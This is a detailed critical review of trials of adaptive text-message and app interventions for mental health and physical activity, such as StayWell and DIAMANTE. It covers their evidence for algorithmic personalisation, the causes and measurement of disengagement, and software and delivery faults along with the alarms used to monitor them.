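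Ghosh and colleagues define personalisation as learning which action works better for a person in a given situation and then choosing it more often. An algorithm can meet this definition even if everyone responds in the same way. If it estimates that suggestions help nearly everyone, as it did for 17 of these 18 users, a fixed rule of sending everyone suggestions more often might work just as well. The test also does not measure whether users walked more than they would have with random suggestions, which requires a comparison group.

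The method needs an algorithm that chooses partly at random, so it would not apply directly to StayWell's algorithm if it always chose the tip with the top prediction. StayWell's researchers could run a similar test by using their software on simulated people whose mood does not depend on which tip they receive. If the real records of sent messages looked like the simulated ones, the algorithm would have learned nothing useful about which tips to send.

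### DIAMANTE

DIAMANTE has the most favourable result for algorithmic selection. Aguilera reports that the adaptive group's daily step count rose by an average of 3.6 steps each day (95 per cent interval 2.5 to 4.8). Over 24 weeks, this was an increase of 606 steps a day, or 19 per cent, equivalent to about six minutes of walking. Over the same period, the random group gained 59 steps a day and the control group, which got only a weekly question about mood, gained 136. The adaptive group's step count rose significantly faster than that of either other group.

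As in StayWell, the group that improved most started in the worst position. The table gives the trial's model-based estimates of daily steps.

| Group | Start | After 24 weeks | Average over the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 3,197 | 3,803 | 3,500 |
| Random | 3,698 | 3,757 | 3,727 |
| Weekly mood question | 3,480 | 3,616 | 3,548 |

Over the whole trial, the adaptive group walked about 230 fewer steps a day than the random group. It overtook the random group around day 154 of 168, and by the end was walking only about 46 more steps a day. Because the groups started at different levels, these differences are not a fair measure of the algorithm. The different starting levels also cast doubt on the trend in the adaptive group's favour. If chance had put people who were unusually inactive at the time into that group, their step counts would probably have risen anyway.

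The raw data make this more plausible. On the first day, the adaptive group averaged 2,277 steps, compared with 3,471 in the random group and 3,701 in the control group. Aguilera reports no significant difference in steps at the start, but that refers to the model's estimates. A simple comparison of the first-day averages gives P values of about 0.03 against the random group and 0.006 against the control group. A single day is a noisy measure, particularly if some people installed the app in the afternoon. Still, the model's starting estimate for the adaptive group is 920 steps above its real first-day average, so some of the group's increase may have come very early, before the algorithm could have learned much.

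The model also makes the result look more certain than it is. It includes a separate average step count for each person (a "random intercept") but only one trend for each group, even though one person may take up walking while another hurts her knee. Because it ignores such differences, it treats thousands of daily step counts as independent evidence about the adaptive group's trend, although they came from only 55 people.

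How much this matters depends on how widely individual trends varied, which the paper does not report. If these trends had a standard deviation of 7.5 steps per day, the difference between the adaptive and random groups would no longer be significant. About a third of people would then end the trial more than 1,270 steps a day above or below their group's trend. This seems quite possible, given that people's average steps had a standard deviation of 2,237. The researchers already have the data to settle the question by letting each person have their own trend in the model.

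The sample was also smaller and more selective than planned. The researchers planned to recruit 276 people but recruited 195 because of the pandemic. They analysed 168, leaving out 13 who never installed the app or deleted it immediately, nine with too little step data, and five whose counts were implausibly high. Requiring at least 28 days of data makes sense for testing what an algorithm can do once it has data to learn from. But the result applies to people who keep the app running, so a clinic that offers the service to all its patients should expect a smaller benefit.

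Even if the advantage is real, it may come from the number of messages rather than the choice of them. The algorithm skipped the feedback message on 6.0 per cent of occasions, compared with 19.5 per cent in the random group, and it also skipped far fewer motivational messages. The adaptive group therefore got about 1.85 messages a day and the random group about 1.56, a difference of some 48 messages over the trial. Using the algorithm may have been a way to find out that more messages work better, but a designer who knew this could send both messages every day without an algorithm.

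In a better control group, each person would receive, day by day, the messages that the algorithm had picked for somebody else. The two groups would then match in the number and mix of messages, so any remaining difference between them would come from fitting messages to the individual.

The benefit also differed by how people were recruited. Among the 63 patients from San Francisco's public clinics, the adaptive group's daily steps rose by 31 per cent, a significantly steeper trend than in the other groups. Among the 105 people who joined online, the adaptive group's steps rose by 12 per cent, and the trend did not differ significantly from the others. Closer contact with staff may have helped the clinic patients, or they may have had less access to similar services. The difference may also be due to chance, as there were about 21 clinic patients per group. StayWell recruited entirely online,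 so its participants are more like DIAMANTE's online group, for whom the advantage of adaptive messages was unclear.

DIAMANTE's outcome was walking. Its participants had symptoms of depression, averaging 10.9 on the PHQ-8 at the start, but the paper does not report whether those symptoms changed. Walking more can improve mood, but an extra 46 steps a day, or even 606, may not do so noticeably. The more useful lesson may be about the algorithm's reward, because a prompt to walk affects steps more directly than a tip about boundaries affects mood.

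### Medication reminders and helpfulness ratings

Researchers sometimes cite the REINFORCE trial as further evidence that choosing messages by algorithm works. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* reports that 60 people with type 2 diabetes got electronic pill bottles, and 29 of them also got daily texts that an algorithm chose. Over six months, those 29 took 74.3 per cent of their doses, compared with 67.7 per cent for the 31 who got only the bottles. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap was 13.6 percentage points (1.7 to 27.1, P = 0.047).

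The control group got no texts apart from occasional technical reminders to connect the bottles. The benefit therefore includes any effect of getting a daily text about medication, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell how much personalisation added. They left out a group with generic messages partly to test the largest effect the programme could have. The benefit is also uncertain. The unadjusted gap is 6.6 points, with an interval from about −9 to 22, so the result is significant only after adjustment. With only 60 people in the trial, adjusting for different characteristics could change the result considerably.

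As separate evidence that the algorithm learned, the researchers report that message features, such as positive wording or feedback on past doses, explained a growing share of the day-to-day variation in adherence, reaching more than 40 per cent by the end of the trial. But the algorithm chose those features using information about the patient, including whether she had already taken that day's medication, so the features could predict adherence even if no message had any effect. An exploratory analysis also put 16 of the 29 patients in a group that responded equally well to every type of message, so personalising the type of message would not benefit them.

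Kumar and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. Their software switched at random between the bandit and random choice, so both methods served the same people over the same months. Users' helpfulness ratings were about 0.3 points higher on the five-point scale when the bandit, rather than random choice, determined whether to include a web link. For whether to explain the reason for an exercise, the difference was about 0.1 points, which could easily be chance.

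The bandit's more frequent use of links explains little of the larger difference, which was 0.3 points. Users preferred messages with links, and 57 per cent of the bandit's rated messages had one, compared with 50 per cent under random choice, but that accounts for only about 0.02 points. The rest arose because users rated messages higher when the bandit had sent them, whether or not they had links. The bandit may have sent links to the users who wanted them, at the times they wanted them, which would be the kind of personalisation its designers hoped for. Alternatively, since so few people gave ratings, a few generous users may have happened to rate more of its messages. The resampling test could help to distinguish these possibilities.

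A helpfulness rating is very different from a symptom score, and the study did not report symptoms. In the exercise study by Song and colleagues, the bandit that chose among fixed texts did little better than random choice, even though it pooled data across all participants, as *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* notes. Pooling data therefore does not guarantee a large gain.

### Trials that have not yet reported results

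Two pilot trials at Northwestern University in Chicago compare adaptive with non-adaptive texts and measure symptoms. One of them, *Digital Mental Health Service for Non-Treatment Seeking Young Adults*, enrolled 120 people aged 18 to 25 who had screened positive for depression or anxiety on Mental Health America's website. For eight weeks they got adaptive messages, non-personalised messages or links to educational pages. Anyone in the first two groups who stopped responding for five days in the first two weeks was randomised again, and half of these people got brief support from a human coach. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

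Northwestern University's *Adaptive Messaging to Support Depression Self-Management* is closer to StayWell in design. It assigns 100 adults with at least moderate depression to adaptive messages (40 people), messages in randomly selected styles (40) or educational links (20), and follows them for six months after treatment. Northwestern gave a start date of January 2025 and an expected completion date of December 2025, and the registry lists no results.

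This second trial rewards its algorithm for engagement, on the theory that people who use the messages more will become less depressed. StayWell's algorithm was designed to improve mood directly. Engagement is easier to measure often, but an algorithm could raise it by sending entertaining messages that teach nothing. The trial measures engagement and depression separately, so the results can at least show whether people who engage more become less depressed.

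With 40 people in each messaging group, the trial could reliably detect only a standardised difference of about 0.63 or larger. If the true difference is 0.13, as in StayWell, the trial has less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting it. The researchers describe the trial as preparation for a larger one, and a non-significant result should not count as evidence against adaptive messaging.

Larger trials are under way for physical activity and weight. Penn State planned one that compares randomly assigned messages with messages chosen by a program that uses the weather forecast and a model of each person's activity. *Testing Responses of Young Adults to Intervention Messages for Promoting Physical Activity*, which appears to be the registry entry for this trial, lists 360 participants and a main completion date of May 2026.

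*Adaptive Goals and Interventions for Lifestyle Enhancement* spreads 759 people across 32 combinations of features. It separately randomises the timing of messages, the rules for choosing their content, and whether people can choose messages themselves. Each feature is on for about half of the participants, so every comparison can use the whole sample and could detect a standardised difference of about 0.2. A mental health trial built this way could test the timing, content and number of messages separately, which neither StayWell nor DIAMANTE could do. However, even 759 people would be too few to detect a difference as small as StayWell's.

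## Why people stop responding and how much that limits benefit

All of these trials depend on people continuing to take part, which researchers call engagement. The word covers at least five measures:

- uptake, the share of people offered a programme who start it;
- reply rate, the share of questions or days that get an answer;
- continued use, or how long people go on before they text "stop" or fall silent;
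- practice, meaning whether they do the exercises;
- completion of the study's questionnaires, which measures cooperation with the researchers as much as use.

Uptake of text-message programmes is hard to measure because researchers rarely know how many people saw the invitation. For apps, app stores at least count downloads. *A one-stop shop* reports that a public app for adults with ADHD was downloaded more than 18,000 times in a year. About 12,000 people actively used it, and about 6,400 came back.

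A programme can do well on one measure of engagement and badly on another. *Small Steps over time* (Meyerhoff, Beltzer and colleagues, 2024) followed 20 people with depression or anxiety through the eight-week Small Steps programme. They replied on 70 per cent of days, and 17 of them (85 per cent) were still replying in week eight. *Investigating the Role of Situational Disruptors in Engagement with Digital Mental Health* (Bhattacharjee, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives daily figures for what appears to be the same group. The average share of people replying each day fell from 93 per cent in the first week to 47 per cent in the eighth. The 17 people still taking part therefore replied on only about 55 per cent of days that week.

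Text4Support sends one-way messages, so it has no reply rate. *Evaluating User Engagement and Satisfaction With Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Obuobi-Donkor, Shalaby and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial that randomised 781 patients in Nova Scotia, none of whom were paid. For six months, 394 got daily texts on top of their usual care. The other 387 got a single text with a link to the province's online mental health resources.

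Among the 130 texting patients who answered the satisfaction survey, 79 per cent said they always or mostly read the messages, but only 30 per cent said they always or mostly did something positive afterwards. Two-thirds of the texting group did not answer, so only 26 per cent of everyone who was sent the texts are known to have read them regularly. The true share could be anywhere from 26 to 93 per cent, depending on how many of those who did not answer read the messages regularly.

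In the texting group, 33 per cent answered the survey, compared with 18 per cent in the control group, a difference of 15 points (95 per cent interval about 9 to 21). Because patients were randomly assigned to the groups, the daily messages probably caused more of them to stay in touch with the researchers. Satisfaction averaged 7.1 out of 10 with the texts and 5.1 with the link, but these scores are less reliable because patients who found the messages useless had little reason to fill in a survey about them.

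### Studies compared with public services

People use these programmes much less outside studies. When Mental Health America offered Small Steps to the public, 5,052 people registered. On average, they replied on 27 per cent of the days when the programme asked for a response, according to Popowski, Li and colleagues in *Predictors of engagement in a publicly available text messaging intervention*. The standard deviation was 30 percentage points and a reply rate cannot go below zero, so many people must have hardly replied while a smaller number replied often.

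Microsoft's *Providing mental health assistance via text messages for young adults* reports a higher figure, an average of 38 days of use in a pilot with 5,000 participants. If this is the same release, the two figures could both be right. Replying on 27 per cent of 56 days comes to about 15 days, but someone who replied only on days 1 and 38 could count as having used the programme for 38 days.

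The drop from 70 to 27 per cent has several likely causes. The 20 people in the study had agreed to be interviewed about the programme for $20 an hour, and researchers read their messages every day. Public users signed up on a website just after taking a mental health screening, perhaps on an especially bad day, and nobody was expecting to hear from them. Liu and colleagues found that only 19.5 per cent of 3,817 public users did a writing exercise that arrived on day four.

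People also stop using apps. *Smartphone apps for mental health* cites a study in which retention fell from 90 per cent in the first week to 50 per cent at eight weeks, almost the same decline as in the small study of Small Steps. In ordinary use, the median app in a review of 93 popular ones kept 3.9 per cent of its users for 15 days, a figure that *Posttraumatic Symptoms as Predictors of Engagement With a Mobile App for Coping* still quoted in 2026. Texting may retain people better, but the figures are not directly comparable, because someone who does nothing still receives texts, whereas an app loses a user as soon as she stops opening it.

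### Reply rates in StayWell

StayWell participants answered 77 per cent of the mood questions on average. Half answered 90 per cent or more, so a minority who rarely answered must have pulled the average down. The average leaves out the 54 people who texted "stop", after 17 days on average. Counting the rest of their questions as unanswered would lower the rate to about 75 per cent.

Few people formally withdraw from text-message programmes. In the 2020 phase of StayWell, Aguilera and colleagues recorded 13 "stop" messages from 303 people, but another 21 people never answered a mood question. A service that counts only formal withdrawals would miss most of the people who disengage.

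Arévalo Avalos and colleagues expected the adaptive group to reply most and the control group least. Instead, the response rate was 81 per cent in the control group, which got only mood questions, 76 per cent with random tips and 74 per cent with adaptive tips. The control group's rate was statistically significantly higher than each of the others. People who got tips received nearly one extra text a day, and the simplest explanation is that the extra texts made them slightly less willing to answer. The drop was small, at three or four replies per person over the programme.

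The feedback messages had a similar result. People who got feedback after a third of their ratings answered 80 per cent of the questions, while those who got it every time answered 76 per cent. The feedback was generic and probably became predictable after a few weeks. This analysis was exploratory, with a P value of 0.039 across the three settings, so it is only weak evidence that less feedback is better.

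### Why people stop

The interviews by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that some people stop responding gradually and others suddenly. Those who stopped gradually said the messages had become repetitive. One compared replying to a chore and said she had "kinda lost interest in it." Another felt she had failed at something if she did not at least read each message and reply.

Small Steps sends more messages to people who reply more (Kornfield, Popowski and colleagues, 2025, *Designing Digital Mental Health Interventions to Meet the Needs of Older Adolescents*). This spares people who are too busy to talk, but it may add to the burden on the most willing participants.

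When participants suddenly stopped responding, the reason usually had little to do with the programme. They described exams, childcare, moving between cities for work, and the death of a friend. One worked in a secure room where phones were banned, so she received the day's texts all at once. She later caught COVID-19, missed several days of messages, and gave up because catching up seemed too hard. She had liked the texts, so a message saying there was nothing to catch up on might have kept her in the programme, while better-chosen tips would not have.

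Message timing is easier for a programme to address than a family crisis. Participants in Meyerhoff and colleagues' study asked for fewer messages, sent at times when they were available. Programmes can meet the request about timing without an algorithm by letting people choose a time, although someone with unpredictable shifts may not be able to name a good one.

Low mood also makes replying harder. In the public release of Small Steps, each extra 10 points of distress at sign-up on the Kessler scale, which runs from 10 to 50, went with a reply rate about 5 percentage points lower. Older people replied more, by about 5 percentage points for every 10 years of age. The researchers analysed distress and age separately, so part of the link between distress and replying could be because younger users were more distressed. Research on other programmes is mixed, though most of the studies that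 *Posttraumatic Symptoms as Predictors of Engagement* cites from one large review also found lower use among people with worse symptoms.

If distress does reduce replies, the people who most need help are the first to stop replying, and the data don't distinguish them from people who have recovered and no longer need the texts. Recovery is a plausible reason for stopping, but few researchers ask about it. *User Engagement Clusters of an 8-Week Digital Mental Health Intervention*, a study of the chatbot Woebot, concluded that improvement may not rise in proportion to use, but it had no control group, so natural recovery may explain this finding. A one-question text asking people who have stopped replying whether they feel better, are too busy or dislike the messages would separate some of these cases, though the people in the worst state would probably still not answer.

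### Whether more use causes more improvement

People who use a programme more tend to improve slightly more. Linardon, Torous and colleagues (2025), in *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps*, found 28 studies of depression and anxiety apps that tested this, using more than 40 different measures of use. In the 13 with enough data to combine, the correlation was 0.16 (95 per cent interval 0.09 to 0.21). Seven other studies reported no significant link but gave no figures, and counting their correlations as zero reduced the combined correlation to 0.11.

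Only 16 of the 89 associations the studies tested were statistically significant, but all 16 went in the expected direction, which would be unlikely by chance alone.

A correlation of 0.16 is small. If it were entirely causal and applied to texting, someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would improve by about 0.8 points more on the PHQ-8, given how widely changes in score varied in StayWell. On the same assumptions, raising the reply rate in the public version of Small Steps from 27 to 70 per cent would add about 1.1 points of improvement, and the 4-percentage-point gap between StayWell's feedback settings would account for about 0.1. Crude measures of use may hide a stronger link, since an app can record that someone opened an exercise but not how seriously they did it.

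The correlation between use and improvement probably doesn't arise only because use helps people. People who feel better may find it easier to keep using a programme, and people with more free time, more motivation or milder problems may both use it more and recover faster. The resulting differences can look large. *Selective Prevention of Depression in Workers Using a Smartphone App* divided its 1,053 app users by how many exercises they had completed. A month after the programme, the estimated share with depression was 1.1 per cent among the 140 heaviest users and 9.0 per cent in the control group. But the control group also included people who would have used the app heavily if they had been given it, and the analysis could not identify them.

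Suppose half the people in a trial would use a programme if they got it. They improve by 4 points without it and 6 with it, so its true effect on them is 2 points. The other half would ignore it and improve by 2 points either way.

| Group | Would use it | Would ignore it | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered the programme | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Control | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Comparing users with non-users in the programme group gives a difference of 4 points, twice the true effect on users. Comparing users with the whole control group, as the workers' trial did, gives 3. Comparing everyone as randomised gives 1, which is the right figure for a health service deciding whether to offer the programme, because half of its patients would ignore it too.

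Researchers can still recover the effect on users. Random assignment raised the share of people using the programme from zero to a half and raised average improvement by 1 point. Dividing 1 by 0.5 gives 2 points, the true effect. Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect. It is the simplest case of an instrumental-variable estimate, which uses something random that changes how much people use a programme (the instrument) to work out the effect of that use.

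The calculation assumes that the offer changes nothing for people who do not use the programme. This is doubtful for texting, because someone can read a tip and benefit from it without replying. If researchers counted only those who replied as users, they would attribute the silent readers' improvement to the people who replied, and the estimate would be too high.

Estimates of the benefit to users also depend on how a trial defines a user. *Engagement With a Remote Symptom-Tracking Platform Among Participants With Major Depressive Disorder* describes a trial that counted anyone who had viewed a progress report at least once in 12 weeks, so people who looked once were counted the same as people who looked every week. Such estimates are rare. The review *User engagement in clinical trials of digital mental health interventions* found 184 articles, of which 140 reported data on use, but only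 two estimated a complier average causal effect.

Researchers can also randomise something that encourages use. Liu and colleagues randomised the reason people were given for writing a supportive message to someone with depression. Telling people that they could help themselves by helping others raised the share who wrote one by 4.6 percentage points (1.6 to 7.7), compared with telling them that they might help others in a way professionals can't. The programme collected no symptom scores after sign-up, so we don't know whether writing made people feel better.

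Adding a symptom questionnaire would not have been enough. If writing the message improved symptoms by 0.2 standard deviations, a wording that persuaded an extra 4.6 per cent of people to write would improve the group average by only 0.009. A trial would need about 185,000 people per group to detect that. A more practical trial would assign people to clearly different amounts of the programme, such as two texts a week or seven, and compare their symptoms. Linardon and colleagues call for trials like this.

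### Personalisation, interactivity and human support

StayWell gives little support to the idea that using an algorithm to choose messages keeps people replying. The adaptive group's reply rate was about 2 percentage points lower than the random group's, with an interval from roughly 6 points lower to 3 points higher. The algorithm hardly changed the mix of messages, so the result mainly shows that weak personalisation doesn't help.

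The writing exercise provides better evidence for adjusting messages to the reader. Liu and colleagues also varied whom people were asked to write to. Among the 1,019 users who were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, the response rate was 9.5 points higher (3.4 to 15.5) with "someone like you" than with "someone who is depressed". Across all users the two wordings did equally well, so "someone like you" must have done about 3.5 points worse among everyone else. This 13-point gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the dozen comparisons in this part of the study. A programme could apply the result without a learning algorithm, using a simple rule based on what people say about themselves at sign-up. But the result comes from one exercise on one day, and the effect might fade if the same phrase appeared every week.

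Kornfield and colleagues asked 12 eighteen-year-olds how to make Small Steps more engaging. The teenagers suggested contact with peers, game-like features and fuller explanations of why the strategies work. Liu and colleagues' experiment partly tested the last idea, as users got either one of two reasons for the exercise or no reason. The more effective reason did 2.6 points better than none, with an interval from −0.5 to 5.8, so a short explanation may help a little.

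Making programmes interactive has not kept people responding either. Small Steps asks questions, offers choices and adjusts its replies, yet its public users responded on only 27 per cent of days. Chatbots are more interactive, but Mu (2026), in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, found completion rates from 2.8 to 94 per cent in a review of 29 trials. Users complained of repetitive content and misunderstood replies. Mu recommends replacing fixed scripts with language models to sustain engagement. In the review's data, however, chatbots that used AI to interpret or write messages reduced depression by 0.52 standard deviations and rule-based ones by 0.59, a difference that could easily be chance. Many of the AI chatbots were older systems, so newer language models may do better, but a trial would have to compare them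 directly with rule-based chatbots to show this.

Human support is the most expensive remedy. The eMPower trial, published in August 2026, tested it by randomising 825 adults with chronic medical conditions in 13 countries to a waitlist, a self-directed online programme, or the same programme with a weekly phone call of up to 15 minutes from a trained non-clinician. The programme combined exercise videos, breathing, meditation and lessons in coping skills. After 12 weeks, scores on a 42-point scale of anxiety and depression had improved more in both programme groups than in the waitlist group, by 2.9 points with the calls (2.0 to 3.8) and 2.6 points without them (1.8 to 3.5).

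The versions with and without calls did not differ significantly on any outcome. The published intervals suggest that the calls improved scores by about 0.3 points, with a plausible range from 0.6 points worse to 1.2 points better. The calls may have had a modest benefit, but most of the improvement came without them. They also did little to keep people in the study. In the version with calls, 80 per cent of people supplied final scores, compared with 78 per cent in the version without them and 95 per cent in the waitlist group.

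These participants had volunteered for a programme of videos and lessons, and everyone in the supported group was offered calls whether or not they were losing interest. Calls might do more for people who have already stopped responding. Northwestern University's pilot for young adults comes closer to testing this, because it uses coaches only for them.

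## Faults between the software and the recipient's phone

Each message depends on several steps: the software receives data, updates its model and picks a category; a scheduler takes a text from the library and queues it; a phone network carries it; and the recipient reads it. A fault at any step can look like an ordinary day without replies, so someone who stops answering may have lost interest or may have stopped receiving texts.

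The most detailed public accounts of these faults concern two apps that send prompts as phone notifications. Oralytics, the toothbrushing programme mentioned earlier, enrolled 79 people for 70 days each. MiWaves tried to help 122 people aged 18 to 25 cut down on cannabis over 30 days. In both, a learning algorithm decided twice a day whether to send a prompt. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes what went wrong in each.

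### Data that never reach the algorithm

DIAMANTE participants lost an average of 20 days of step data, with a standard deviation of 33 days, so some people must have lost months while many lost very little. The average loss was 26 days in the control group, 20 in the random group and 14 in the adaptive group, and the gap between the control and adaptive groups is on the edge of statistical significance. The adaptive group got the most texts, which may have reminded people to keep the app running. If people tend to lose data on days when they hardly move, the groups' step counts are not quite comparable.

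Bad data can also make a message false. One of DIAMANTE's texts read "Yesterday, you did not reach your goal", and someone who had gone for a long walk without her phone could have received it.

Oralytics lost data when people docked their toothbrushes badly, because the brushes had no storage. Its algorithm also requested each person's data from another program, which did not process requests above a limit. The requests exceeded that limit once enough people had joined the trial. The pilot had only 10 participants, probably too few to reveal this problem.

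The model update can fail even when the data arrive. MiWaves ran its algorithm and the program that managed its messages on one rented computer, which twice ran short of memory. The algorithm crashed during one daily update and restarted with the previous day's model, so participants would not have noticed the failure.

### The StayWell coding error

Arévalo Avalos and colleagues report that "an internal coding error" kept 97 people in StayWell's adaptive group from getting the algorithm's messages as intended. They removed all 97 from the trial. They do not report which messages these people got instead, how long the fault lasted or how they found it. The fault was the programme's second such error, after the one that gave everyone random messages in 2020.

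The bias from removing these people depends on whom the error affected. If it affected everyone who joined the adaptive group in a given month, the researchers could repair the comparison by also dropping the people who joined the other groups that month. But if it affected people with too few mood ratings for the model to run, removing them takes the least responsive people out of the adaptive group and leaves similar people in the other two.

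There were enough of these people to change the result. About 80 of them would have supplied final scores if they had done so at the same rate as the rest of the adaptive group. If their PHQ-8 scores had fallen by 2.50 points, as the random group's did, putting them back into the analysis would cut the adaptive group's advantage over random tips from 0.64 to 0.51 points. If they had not improved at all, the advantage would disappear. The paper reports only the result without them, which estimates what the algorithm does when it works. Including them would measure the service as it ran, which is what a buyer would get.

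The published group sizes are also hard to explain. The software assigned people in balanced blocks, so the 1,272 people who enrolled should have formed three groups of about 424. But the adaptive group must have had at least 475 members, because the researchers analysed 378 and removed 97. The random and control groups had 377 and 366. The 54 people who texted "stop" cannot account for the gap. Even if they all came from the random and control groups, those groups would have averaged only about 399 members. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues do not explain the difference.

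The researchers may have recruited replacements for the 97 and put them straight into the adaptive group, which would explain why it ended up almost the same size as the others. The table of participants' characteristics provides some support for this. It gives past use of mental health services for all 378 people in the adaptive group, but for only 196 in the control group and 142 in the random group. If the researchers added that question partway through the trial, everyone analysed in the adaptive group joined after that point, and many people in the other groups joined before it. This is only an inference, and replacement alone would not explain why the control and random groups differ from each other.

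If the adaptive group did join later, the trial partly compared people from different months, when the advertisements may have reached different audiences. That could be why this group started with worse symptoms and more trouble paying for basic needs. It also had fewer Asian or Pacific Islander participants (4 per cent, compared with 9 and 10 per cent in the other groups). Random assignment would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand trials, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even allowing for the table's 25 or so characteristics, each of which could have differed by chance.

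The published dates are too inconsistent to answer the question. The trial paper says the study ended in June 2022 in one place and July in another, while Figueroa and colleagues report that recruitment to the random group ran until September. The researchers could resolve this by publishing how many people joined each group each month.

The 2020 error did less damage to the data because the software still chose each type of tip with a probability of one in two and each time window with a probability of one in three. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues knew those probabilities, so they could later analyse the same messages as a micro-randomised trial.

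### From the scheduler to the reader

Messages can fail to reach participants even when the algorithm works correctly. Oralytics staff once noticed that only a few participants had prompts waiting on their phones. The algorithm had produced a schedule for everyone, but the program that collected the schedules did not wait long enough to receive them all and sent some people blank ones. The team fixed the fault on the next business day.

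On the first day of the MiWaves trial, the researchers removed some fraudulent participants but didn't update the algorithm's list of participants. Because the list no longer matched the people in the trial, the system gave one participant the decision meant for another. The mistake affected only whether someone got a prompt. In a programme that quotes people's own answers back to them, the same mistake would send one person's private answers to another.

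Errors in the message library are harder to notice. If someone files a distress-tolerance text under helpful thinking, the algorithm counts the reader's rating towards the wrong category. StayWell and DIAMANTE both had English and Spanish texts, so their software could also have sent a tip in the wrong language.

Time zones caused two problems in MiWaves. When people travelled to another zone and missed a check-in, the system skipped that decision and passed on empty or duplicate data. This affected less than 3 per cent of decisions, so the team left those data out of the model's updates and put off a repair. But the empty data also stopped the algorithm's clock for that person, so every later decision used the wrong time of day. The team fixed the clock fault within two business days. A texting programme that infers time zones from area codes will send a 9 am tip at 6 am local time to someone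 who has moved from New York to California.

Researchers usually can't tell what happens to a text after it leaves the sender's system. A phone company may block it as spam, or the phone may be out of service. Aguilera acknowledges that the DIAMANTE researchers know when they sent messages, but not whether or when anyone read them. A reply is better evidence of delivery than a sending log, but in StayWell a mood rating shows only that the mood question arrived, not that the tip did. The algorithm can't distinguish a blocked question from an ignored one. If a spam filter blocked texts with links, users would appear not to respond to links.

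Phone numbers can also pass from one person to another. StayWell verified each number at sign-up and rejected internet-based ones, which scammers often use. Of 1,717 people screened, 445 failed this check or left the enrolment form incomplete. But a check at sign-up cannot show whether the participant still has the number on day 50. If she has given it up and the phone company has reassigned it, a stranger will get the mood question, and any answer will go into her model. A relative's answer can also go into her model if the family shares a phone.

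Ordinary text messages are not end-to-end encrypted, so the phone companies that carry them can read them. They also stay on the phone and may appear on its locked screen. StayWell used a platform that complies with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, but this does not stop other people from seeing messages on the recipient's phone. A partner or colleague who sees a daily question about mood can guess what the programme is for. Designers can reduce this risk by using neutral wording and warning people at sign-up, although neutral wording can't hide much when the tip is about drinking or panic.

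Opting out can fail too. DIAMANTE accepted "STOP" and its Spanish equivalent, "PARAR", but a system that recognises only exact words may miss "please don't text me any more". Texts already queued may still go out after someone has left. Before launch, a team can test for both faults by texting several versions of "stop" from its own phones and waiting a week to see whether anything arrives.

Neither StayWell nor DIAMANTE reports how many texts failed to arrive, reached the wrong person or went out after someone had opted out. These rates could be very low, but a service with tens of thousands of subscribers should measure them. If 1 per cent of numbers were reassigned during a programme with 54,000 subscribers, 540 strangers would get its messages.

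### Checks and alarms

Trella and colleagues use the term "algorithm fidelity" for the algorithm's part in protecting participants and keeping the data usable for research. Most of the work comes before launch. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing the algorithm on simulated people built from earlier data, varying how strongly they respond and how much data goes missing. The team then feeds artificial data through the whole system and runs a small supervised pilot. The paper also recommends keeping the version under development separate from the one in use, so that a half-tested change cannot enter a running trial.

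During the trial, the software checks itself and emails the team when something looks wrong. Trella and colleagues sort problems by urgency. Red problems, such as sending far too many prompts, threaten participants or the usefulness of the data. Yellow ones stop the algorithm from learning or personalising. The team only needs to record green ones, so that the later analysis can allow for them.

Choosing the threshold for an alarm is hard because a working algorithm sometimes produces odd runs of messages by chance. Oralytics classed it as a red problem if someone got a prompt at every decision for seven days, or at none. MiWaves set its limits at prompts for more than 80 per cent of decisions or fewer than 20 per cent. The table gives the chance that a correctly working algorithm would exceed the upper limit in one week of 14 decisions.

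| Upper limit | If each prompt has a probability of 0.5 | If each prompt has a probability of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Oralytics: a prompt at every decision | 0.006% | 4.4% |
| MiWaves: a prompt at more than 80% of decisions | 0.6% | 45% |

Both algorithms could use any probability from 0.2 to 0.8. Even at 0.5, which produces the fewest false alarms, MiWaves should have had about six false alarms over four weeks with 122 people, counting both limits. Yet Trella and colleagues report that neither trial detected a problem of this kind. The team may have dismissed such alarms as chance, or the check may have worked differently from its description. Developers could run each alarm on simulated data before launch to measure how often it goes off by chance, and break the system on purpose to test whether the alarm goes off.

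Counting the messages in each category would probably not have exposed StayWell's coding error, because the algorithm's normal mix of categories looked much like a random draw. Replaying the algorithm's decisions would be a better check. The team reruns the model on the data the software had on a given morning and compares its choices with the messages actually sent. If a fault had replaced the algorithm's choices with random draws from seven options, a replay for 20 people would produce about three matches instead of 20, so one morning's messages would be enough to reveal it.

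Automated alarms also miss faults, such as Oralytics' blank schedules, which staff noticed on a dashboard. Trella and colleagues argue that serious faults would have gone undetected without monitoring. This seems likely, but their evidence comes from two trials they ran themselves. Both trials used apps, so their alarms did not cover phone companies or reassigned numbers. A texting service would need its own alarms for these, such as one triggered by a sudden fall in replies among customers of one phone company.

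### Fallback rules and records

The team needs to decide in advance what the software will do when part of the system fails. If Oralytics could not build a person's schedule, it sent each prompt with a fixed probability of 0.5. This happened three times, when the algorithm lost contact with its own database, and the team had not found the cause when it published its account. Each morning, the system gave every phone a new 70-day schedule. If the new schedule did not arrive, as when the algorithm crashed on two days, the phone kept following the old one. The later part of the schedule relied less on the person's recent data, and after the first two weeks of the schedule every prompt had a probability of 0.5. If incoming data were faulty, the system stored them but did not use them to update the model.

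MiWaves also switched to a probability of 0.5 when its algorithm could not respond, and kept the last working model when an update failed. Similarly, the forthcoming ADAPT trial of physical activity plans to keep the most recent component that passed its checks if an update fails (*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, 2026). This preserves some personalisation, but only if the checks can detect a bad update.

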